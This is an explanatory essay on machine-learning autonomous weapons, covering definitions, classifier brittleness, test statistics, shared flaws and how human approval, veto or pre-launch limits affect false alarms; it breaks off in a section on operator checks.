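# Trust in fully autonomous machine-learning weapons and the role of human override

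## Autonomous weapons, trust and human override: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner to stop. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, now allows engineers to build autonomous weapons that target vehicles and people on the ground. The speed that makes these weapons useful also leaves less time to catch their errors. If a weapon takes a second to decide and fire, its supervisor has about a second to notice that the decision was wrong. In an April 2026 policy paper, the American advocacy group ARI observed that the case for autonomy and the case against it rest on the same facts. Crews most want autonomy when attacks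 come too fast for them or the enemy has jammed their radio links, which is also when nobody can step in.

### Three kinds of weapon

Much of the debate uses definitions from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that the White House ordered the department to update in June 2026. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, where "engage" means attack. This category includes supervised autonomous weapons, which also select their own targets but are designed so that operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

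A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, even if much else is automatic. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even though its seeker locks on after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. If the operator selects a group of targets, it must be a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

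The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), imagines a drone swarm launched against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, and the answer decides whether it is still semi-autonomous. Tan also shows that a weapon's classification can depend as much on the orders governing its use as on its engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as a supervised weapon, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that operators still had to approve each attack.

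The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes "select" to cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as well as the final choice. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) also stresses that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know which specific target it will hit, or exactly when and where. By that test a landmine resembles a crude autonomous weapon, whereas the Pentagon's directive does not cover mines. The ICRC cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to help a person decide.

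A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover command software that can assign targets to drones with no person in between. Their reasoning is hard to fault on the directive's terms, because the directive's test is who selects the target, and the drone in such a network only carries out a selection made elsewhere.

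Many writers instead describe a human as "in the loop", who must approve, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. These terms roughly match the semi-autonomous and supervised categories. Contrary to a common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the directive's 2012 version. It also holds for the 2023 version, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Human Rights Watch (2023) prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act. Operators need to know which step of the attack the requirement applies to and how many seconds they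 have, but neither phrase specifies these.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to find a rocket launcher in farmland. The attack has six steps, and a person can act at each of them, but more effectively at some than at others.

| Step | What happens | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The camera registers a warm, truck-sized object and the software marks it. | The operator can watch the video and redirect the search, but may never notice an object that the software leaves unmarked. |
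| Classification | The software labels the object "rocket launcher" and attaches a score. | The operator can compare the label with the picture and with reports from other sensors or troops. |
| Selection | The object becomes the one to attack. | In a semi-autonomous weapon the operator makes this choice. In an autonomous weapon the software makes it. |
| Authorisation | The attack receives permission under the law of war and the unit's rules of engagement. | A commander can ask who else is nearby, then refuse or wait. With an autonomous weapon, the commander gave permission before launch, for a type of target and not for this object. |
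| Firing | The drone dives. | The operator can delay or withhold the command, if the weapon waits for one. |
| Abort | The drone breaks off its dive. | The operator can call it off until the last moments, given a working radio link. |

The later a person acts, the more they depend on what the software has already done. A commander who authorises the strike sees an object that the software has already labelled, but none of the objects it passed over. The ICRC warns that interrupting an autonomous machine can also be more dangerous than waiting, because an aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air. A drone that aborts its attack still carries its warhead, so someone must have planned where it goes next.

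### Written rules and learned behaviour

Older air defence weapons, such as the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot on land, run on instructions that programmers wrote by hand. A simplified rule might label an object hostile if it is descending towards the defended area above a certain speed and does not reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An engineer can read that rule, work out its result for any input and, after an accident, trace which condition led to the shot. ARI stresses this traceability but acknowledges that such weapons have had tragic accidents. A readable rule can still give the wrong result, as this one would if a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder were descending fast.

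A trained classifier learns to label pictures from examples, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. Engineers collect a large set of pictures that people have labelled ("tank", "bus", "tractor"). The program uses many internal numbers to compute a score for each label, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the program's labels mostly agree with the human ones. For a new picture *x*, the classifier computes a score *s*(*x*), say between 0 and 1, and the software reports a target whenever *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold *t* that people have set. An engineer can print out every internal number and still be unable to explain why one picture scored 0.93.

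Such software is prone to brittleness, the tendency to perform well in familiar conditions and fail sharply in unfamiliar ones. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on the landscapes of Russia or Germany. A wrong label can still come with a high score, so the operator can't tell from the score that anything has changed.

Machine learning is only one source of unpredictability in autonomous weapons. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a weapon works as intended, from predictability, which can mean knowing the process by which the weapon works (the narrow sense) or knowing what will result from using it (the broad sense). A landmine can be very reliable and, in the narrow sense, very predictable, because it explodes under anything above a certain weight. But the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step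 on it or when. A loitering munition, a missile that circles until it detects a particular radar signal, is also unpredictable in the broad sense. It needs no learned software, yet its user cannot know which radar it will strike or whether there are civilians beside that radar. A weapon that uses a learned classifier loses much of its narrow predictability as well.

### False alarms, misses and unintended engagements

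A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of a threat or valid target where there is none, and a miss is a failure to report one that is there. Lowering the threshold *t* reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the drone's programmers lower it from 0.9 to 0.6, the software will report more of the real rocket launchers but also more farm machinery. If the scores of launchers and farm machinery overlap, no threshold can eliminate both errors. The proportion of reports that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all observed objects that really are threats or valid targets.

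The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A warship may sink if it misses an incoming missile, whereas a drone that misses a launcher has often lost an opportunity. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts this kind of trade-off in its definition of failure, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than "never engaging targets".

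An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. It differs from false alarms and misses, which are errors in the software's report. A false alarm leads to an unintended engagement only if no person or other safeguard stops the attack. An unintended engagement can also happen without a false alarm, for example when the software correctly identifies a launcher but the weapon strikes the house next to it.

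The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch read the change as a narrowing that could leave out indirect harm, such as harm to civilians when an attack damages infrastructure they depend on. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The 2023 definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which partly addresses the concern, but it still excludes harm that the commander judged acceptable beforehand. A weapon with no unintended engagements could still kill people unlawfully, because an attack can be unlawful even when it goes as the commander intended.

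### Trust, reliance and calibration

Soldiers' trust in a weapon can mean their attitude towards it or how they use it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They argued that the attitude guides the behaviour when a machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand it completely. But trust and reliance do not always match. An operator may distrust a classifier but accept its targets because there is no time to check them, or trust it but have orders to confirm every target. A questionnaire about attitudes will therefore not show how soldiers behave under fire.

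Lee and See define misuse as relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse as rejecting its capabilities. An operator misuses the system by approving a strike on a tractor because it is labeled "launcher" on the screen. A crew that ignores a correct missile warning after a week of false ones is an example of disuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself, can lead to misuse.

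Calibrated trust lies between the two. Kraus et al. (2019), who study automated driving, describe it as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs. For a weapon, this means relying on the system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. A classifier might label 98 of 100 vehicles correctly in open desert but only 70 of 100 in a town. The same habit of checking would not suit both places, and an operator who learned it in the desert has no reason to change it unless something reveals that the classifier is less accurate in the town.

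People want more from a weapon than accuracy. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use words connected with trust and found four clusters of meaning: reliable and capable, which make up performance trust, and sincere and ethical, which make up moral trust. The philosopher Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies the scheme to targeting. A system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them capably and reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraints to protect those civilians, and it could deserve more moral trust because of them. Wood adds that trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may distrust a highly lethal drone that an army fighting an equal opponent would trust.

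A machine may not be capable of sincerity. Malle and Ullman's evidence doesn't settle the question, because it concerns what people mean by their words. Wood's example suggests a way around the problem, because the safeguards in the second system show that the people who deploy it sincerely respect the laws of war. Much of the moral trust that people place in a weapon may really be trust in whoever designed it, set its limits and chose to send it, which accuracy scores don't measure.

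### Three forms of override

Human override is a person's power to refuse, correct or stop a machine's decision before it takes effect. People can exercise it by approving an attack before the weapon fires, by vetoing an attack already under way, or by setting limits before launch. How much control this gives them depends largely on what the weapon does if they do nothing.

A weapon that needs approval does not fire if the operator says nothing. Semi-autonomous weapons normally work this way, and the ICRC considers direct human control over targeting the most effective answer to the unpredictability of autonomy. Requiring approval slows the response, and it fails as a safeguard if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen. It also requires a communication link, at least until the operator gives approval.

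Supervised autonomous weapons give the operator a veto, so an attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The ICRC says the operator must have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent link or a physical switch. Even then, it expects problems from automation bias and from what it calls the moral buffer, the operator's habit of shifting responsibility onto the machine. One remedy it suggests is to design weapons that always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they attack. A long enough pause makes a veto almost as protective as requiring approval, but it also removes some of the speed for which the army bought the weapon.

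Limits set before launch restrict what kinds of target the weapon may attack, and where, for how long and in what surroundings it may do so. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, or else to stop or request the operator's input. Limits work at any speed and without a radio link, so they may be the only form of override left once a fully autonomous weapon is out of contact. They are an override only in a loose sense, because the commander rules out whole classes of decision in advance but cannot correct a particular decision that turns out to be wrong. In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons already depended heavily on limits, as most were fixed in place, attacked only objects or vehicles, and operated autonomously for short periods, at sea or around military bases.

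Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. The software needs a clock and a good estimate of the drone's position to keep it inside a ten-kilometre square for thirty minutes. Restricting its attacks to rocket launchers is harder because the classifier must identify targets correctly. If a bus drives into the square after launch, the classifier is its only protection.

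## Theory: why a system that passes its tests can fail in war

A classifier's test score measures how well it labelled the pictures in the test. Engineers often set those pictures aside from the same collection they use for training, so both sets share the same seasons, cameras and landscapes. An army then uses the weapon somewhere else, against people who are trying to defeat it. Even an accurate test score can be a poor guide to how well the classifier will work there.

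### How brittleness arises

The simplest cause is a change in the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the pictures change but their correct labels do not. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a radar example in which the same types of vehicle show less shadow from a steeper angle, so a classifier that learned to use shadows may lose part of its evidence. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes. If launchers are much rarer on the battlefield than in the training set, a larger share of the classifier's launcher reports will be false. In a concept shift, the pictures stay the same but the correct labels change. If an army captures enemy tanks and uses them itself, its classifier will keep labelling them hostile.

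Training on varied data does not remove the problem if the tests are narrow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers adjust it to do better in the European tests, they may make it worse in the tropics, and the tests would not show this.

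A classifier can also learn an accidental cue. The ethicist French, in *War and Technology*, recounts an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When tested on 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had built a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Many of their subjects trusted it, even though they were graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning.

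The experiment was small and deliberately set up to fail, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. An army could easily cause the same failure by accident. Suppose it photographs its rocket launchers on the bare earth of a test range and civilian lorries on roads. A classifier could get a perfect score on these pictures by recognising bare earth. It would miss a launcher on asphalt and mistake a tractor in a ploughed field for a launcher. Testing it on more pictures from the same range would make the engineers more confident without revealing the error.

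Enemies can cause such failures deliberately. French also describes how MIT researchers altered the colours on a model turtle so that a Google classifier identified it as a rifle. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, lists threats that include hacking the software, feeding it false data, and exploiting its predictable reactions. An enemy who learns that a drone attacks anything shaped like a launcher can put a wooden decoy next to a clinic, or hide the real launcher under the shell of a farm trailer. The enemy may also tamper with the training data beforehand, which IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists as a way to corrupt the software that advises commanders. Because an enemy looks for the classifier's weakest point, average performance under random conditions such as bad weather does not predict how the weapon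 will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

The classifier's confidence score often gives no warning of this. A typical classifier computes a raw score *z* for each label it knows, then converts these scores into shares that add up to 100%. The share for label *k* is e^(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the labels. Suppose the only labels are "launcher", "tractor" and "bus", and a field ambulance gets raw scores of 9, 2 and 1. The software reports a launcher with 99.9% confidence. It has no label for an unfamiliar object, so the percentage shows only how far "launcher" outscored "tractor" and "bus". Scharre cites an experiment in which classifiers identified animals, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that people saw as static or wavy lines.

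Engineers can add a second program to flag unfamiliar inputs, but that program needs a threshold too. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), expecting one threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly is often unrealistic. A filter strict enough to reject the ambulance would also reject real launchers in odd light.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

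Cummings (2026), an engineer and former Navy pilot, points out in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that militaries rarely share how their AI performs. Most public measurements come from related tasks, such as finding landmines or missing people from the air. They test detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture.

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors on pictures from Italy to find two types of landmine on the ground, then tested them on pictures from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American pictures, some by much more than others. The table shows four of them. Its first two columns give mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and makes fewer false reports.

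| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, United States | Share of mines found, United States | Share of reports correct, United States | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 40% | 46% | 401 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 18% | 54% | 110 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 58% | 86% | 52 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 68% | 88% | 22 |

YOLOv12-Small scored best of the 35 detectors on the Italian test, so an engineer relying on those results would have picked it. In the United States it missed most of the mines, and more than half of its reports were wrong. Lekhak and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the dataset had swapped the names of the two mine types in the American pictures. Correcting this raised one family of detectors' average score on those pictures by about 25 percentage points. Some of the apparent brittleness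 was therefore due to mislabeling, which is a reason for caution about any single dataset.

Darkness had a more extreme effect in a study of drones that search for missing people. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) fixed the thresholds of three detectors on clear pictures, as a rescue team would before a mission, then simulated rain, smoke, dust, darkness and other conditions. On one dataset, heavy rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had found in clear pictures. A simulated dusk, with about 4.5% of the original light, made them miss everyone they had found, on both datasets. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Training on milder darkness helped a little with simulated darkness but not with real night photographs.

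These results would have been hard to predict from the images. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet one detector found 39% of people in one and only 6% in the other. The operator would also get no warning of these failures, since a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks the same to the operator as an empty one.

Fog can also cause software that watches for small drones to miss them. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026), about 81% of one detector's reports in fog were correct, but its mean average precision (mAP) was only 44.5% because it missed the drones that the fog obscured. A crew that judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was working well. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that a single infrared detector scored 0.608, 0.543 and 0.291 on three datasets but 0.001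 on a fourth, which consisted of satellite images of tiny ships.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the most directly military test. A team from European research institutes and arms companies tested eight types of detector, trained on civilian pictures, on unpublished footage from France and Norway that included T-72 tanks and self-propelled guns. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car, yet the best approached an average precision of just 30%. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened them from the ground. The study shows that civilian training transfers badly to military scenes, but not how a weapon trained on military pictures would perform.

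Many of these errors are misses, but a miss can still kill people if an attacking drone's software fails to detect a family standing beside the target. The landmine results show that false reports can also rise sharply.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon makes a wrongful attack in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could plausibly be after a clean run, testers ask which value would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

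(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

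The formula does not determine what rate is acceptable. Society settled on risk thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, but *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) notes that governments have not agreed on any for AI. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten wrongful attacks, on average, in every 10,000.

Independent trials are also scarcer than images. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next one right. The military footage that Liezenga and colleagues used has 3,316 frames but only 80 videos. If a detector made no mistakes on it, counting each frame as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.09% on its error rate, while counting each video would give 3.75%, about forty times higher. Lekhak and colleagues cite a landmine study by Baur and others in which accuracy was 99.3%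 when researchers withheld the test scenes only partly from training, and 71.5% when they withheld them completely.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of 3,000 clean trials took place at night, the bound for night attacks alone is 3/30, or 10%. If none did, there is no bound for night attacks, and the detectors in the rescue study show how bad the true figure could be. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 24 combinations. Testing each to a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take 72,000 clean trials, and the enemy could still create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

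Retraining also invalidates the bound, because the new model may fail where the old one did not. According to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), armies buy platforms over decades but need to change the AI models inside them within days or hours. No army can run 3,000 field trials every few days. Simulation is much cheaper, and *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, reports that simulation can reproduce many trends from real tests. But the results depend on how accurate the simulation is, and its programmers can include only the conditions they have thought of.

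### Lessons from self-driving cars

American regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes, which has created a large public record of how learned software performs outside testing. Cummings sorted the 2023 crashes in California into four groups. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and another vehicle had hit it from behind. In 33%, the software had failed to cope with another road user's unexpected behavior. Missed obstacles accounted for 10% and bad planning for 7%. Designers had anticipated the two smallest groups, but the two largest emerged only once the cars were on real roads, which is why Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI.

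A sensible reaction can be wrong in an unforeseen situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. The software then pulled the car over to the kerb, which would have been reasonable after many collisions, but in this case it dragged her about 20 feet.

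These figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they do not show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The cause of the phantom braking is also partly inferred from the rear-end collisions. Cummings adds that the companies rely on remote staff to help cars in difficulty, so she rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. This does not settle which is safer, but it means the cars' record partly reflects human help, which a drone cannot call for when the enemy has jammed its radio.

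### Identical copies and the time to intervene

Waymo had to recall all its self-driving vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. They ran the same software, so they shared the same flaw. Scharre based an argument about weapons on this point. He assumed that an autonomous weapon works properly most of the time, perhaps more reliably than a person, and asked how much damage a malfunctioning one could do before someone stopped it.

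The harm a flaw can do depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the attacks come, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far it can travel, how long a person takes to intervene, and how many copies are in use. Suppose *N* drones carry *m* munitions each and make *r* attacks an hour each, and someone halts them after *T* hours. If a flaw makes every attack wrong, the number of wrongful attacks is *N* times the smaller of *m* and *rT*. Fifty drones that carry four munitions each and attack every fifteen minutes will make 50 wrongful attacks if someone halts them after fifteen minutes. After an hour they will have made 200 and run out of munitions.

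Scharre compared weapons that could all carry the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. Its sensor might mistake a civilian radar for an enemy one, but the missile could hit that radar only if it was near the chosen target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to encounter something it misidentifies, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with the same sensor could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, they might still approve the first wrong one, but could refuse the rest after learning of the mistake.

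Shared flaws change the pattern of errors even when the average number of errors stays the same. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly in some situation, on average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. If 1,000 copies of a weapon all fire wrongly in one situation out of every 1,000, the average is again one, but the errors come a thousand at a time. Scharre reports a real case of a shared flaw, harmless in the end, in which eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line.

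The difference is smaller in practice. Soldiers share training, orders and faulty intelligence, so their mistakes aren't independent. Copies of a weapon in different places receive different inputs, and a flaw that appears only in fog won't affect copies in clear weather. But fog can cover a whole front, and an enemy who finds a trick that fools one copy can use it on all of them.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

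Scharre also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways nobody has foreseen, and when they are also tightly coupled, each failure triggers the next before anyone can respond. Perrow called these accidents normal because they will happen eventually however careful everyone is, not because they are frequent.

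Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve opened and failed to close, and its warning light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had planned for the combination.

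An autonomous weapon that passes a classifier's output straight to the trigger is tightly coupled by design. Requiring an operator to approve each attack adds some slack, if the operator has time to use it.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations have disputed Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were much rarer than expected for such dangerous work. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and a willingness to let junior people act. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow.

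Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has had no accident may not have run for long enough to have one. It also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and a commander needs to know whether to expect one every year or every century. The Berkeley findings are more useful for deciding what to do, but they come from crews who practised daily with equipment they knew well. A team whose software changes every week has less chance to learn how it behaves. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from accidents. Cummings credits shared accident reports with helping airlines solve their problems with automation in the 1990s, and finds that self-driving car companies do not share what they learn. Armies have even stronger reasons for secrecy than these companies do.

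### Human error and newer models

People also fail in war. Tired or frightened soldiers shoot at civilians and at their own side, and some commit atrocities out of anger, which no machine would do. Accuracy scores for software mean little without a human score for comparison. The detector studies above compare machines only with other machines, so they do not show that a person looking at the same dark photographs would have found many more of the 759 people.

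A person who can't see well in the dark usually knows it, and can wait or ask for help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who has to decide what to do next can look at the video and see that the man has no weapon. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody in radio range to stop it. Commanders also can't easily set limits beforehand to prevent the mistake, because they may not know that the software could make it.

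French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and gives the example of Michael Campbell, a Marine colonel whose tank unit had orders to destroy three enemy tanks in Somalia. As the Americans approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards them. Campbell's superiors and crews urged him to fire, but something about the movement made him hesitate. Then children climbed out of the hatches. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. This is only one story, and it ended well. Nearly everyone present was making the same mistake, which counts against the idea that people err independently, but one person with the authority to refuse was enough to prevent the attack.

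The other common objection is that the models are improving fast, which is partly true. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that foundation models, which learn general visual features from huge collections of pictures before engineers adapt them to a task, perform better when conditions change. The score of RF-DETR-Large, which is built on a foundation model, fell by only 9% between Italy and the United States. Artificial training pictures help when real ones are scarce, especially if they are varied, and adding even a few real pictures can help a great deal.

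Newer models are not always more robust, however. The second most robust design in the landmine test, Faster R-CNN, dates from 2015, while the 2026 generation of the YOLO family did no better in the United States than older versions. Hofmeijer and colleagues still find large losses where data are scarce, as they often are for military targets. Models trained on ordinary colour photographs may also work poorly with thermal cameras. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes a radar foundation model tested on twelve benchmarks. Its developers found that it withstood the speckled noise typical of radar images, but say they have not yet shown that it copes with a different sensor, resolution or viewing geometry.

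Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, wants to keep chatbots and other generative models away from weapons until engineers can model and predict their hallucinations, or invented outputs. Some of the evidence in her 2026 paper is out of date. She cites GPT-4's weak spatial reasoning and says that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics, but newer models solve research-level problems. Skill at mathematics is not evidence that a model can recognise a lorry through dust, however, and her condition would still require engineers to predict the errors, however rare they became.

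Even where a more robust model exists, it may be too slow to use on the weapon. On a powerful data-centre chip, RF-DETR-Large processed 22 pictures a second and YOLOv12-Small processed 401. A small drone carries a much weaker chip and has to steer by what it detects, so its builders have a strong reason to choose the faster model, even though it was less robust in the landmine test.

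## Theory: false alarms, speed and what a human check can add

If real threats are rare enough, most of a detector's alarms will be false, even if it works as well in war as it did in tests. A person who checks the alarms can reject many of the false ones if they have information the detector lacks and enough time to use it.

### Rare threats

Suppose an air defence radar tracks 100,000 contacts, which may be missiles, aircraft, drones or birds. One in 1,000 is hostile. A detector flags 99% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 hostile contacts, but also 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are correct, or about 9%.

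Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(hostile, given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 999. A hostile contact is 99 times as likely to trigger a flag as a non-hostile one (99% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 99. That makes them 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

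This is easy to miss in testing. If engineers test the detector on equal numbers of hostile and friendly contacts, 99% of its flags will be correct. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, and here it lowers 99% to 9%. The formula holds only if the mix of contacts is all that has changed, and it requires the new base rate, which an army may not know.

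The false alarm rate has to be very low to make up for a low base rate. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers who build intrusion detectors still don't have a clear idea of how low. In the radar example, the rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 1 in 9,000 for nine in ten to be correct. To show a rate below 1 in 9,000, testers would need about 27,000 friendly contacts in a row without a false alarm.

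The base rate in combat can be lower than one in 1,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the board called a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy. At that ratio, only about 2% of the example detector's flags would be correct. Because several batteries could detect the same aircraft, the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. It warned that even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

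### What a second opinion is worth

If an operator checks every flag, passing 95% of the true alarms and rejecting 90% of the false ones, about 94 hostile contacts and 100 others get through. The chance that a contact is hostile therefore rises from 9% for those the detector flags to 48% for those the operator passes. If the operator tends to make the same mistakes as the detector and rejects only half of the false alarms, the chance rises only to 16%.

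| Who checks the flags | Hostile contacts passed | Other contacts passed | Chance that a passed contact is hostile | Hostile contacts missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| An operator with independent information | 94 | 100 | 48% | 6 |
| An operator who shares the detector's errors | 94 | 500 | 16% | 6 |

Both operators confirm 95% of real threats, so each adds five misses per 100 hostile contacts. They differ in how often they confirm the detector's false alarms. The better operator confirms 10% of them, so a confirmation multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). The other confirms 50%, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

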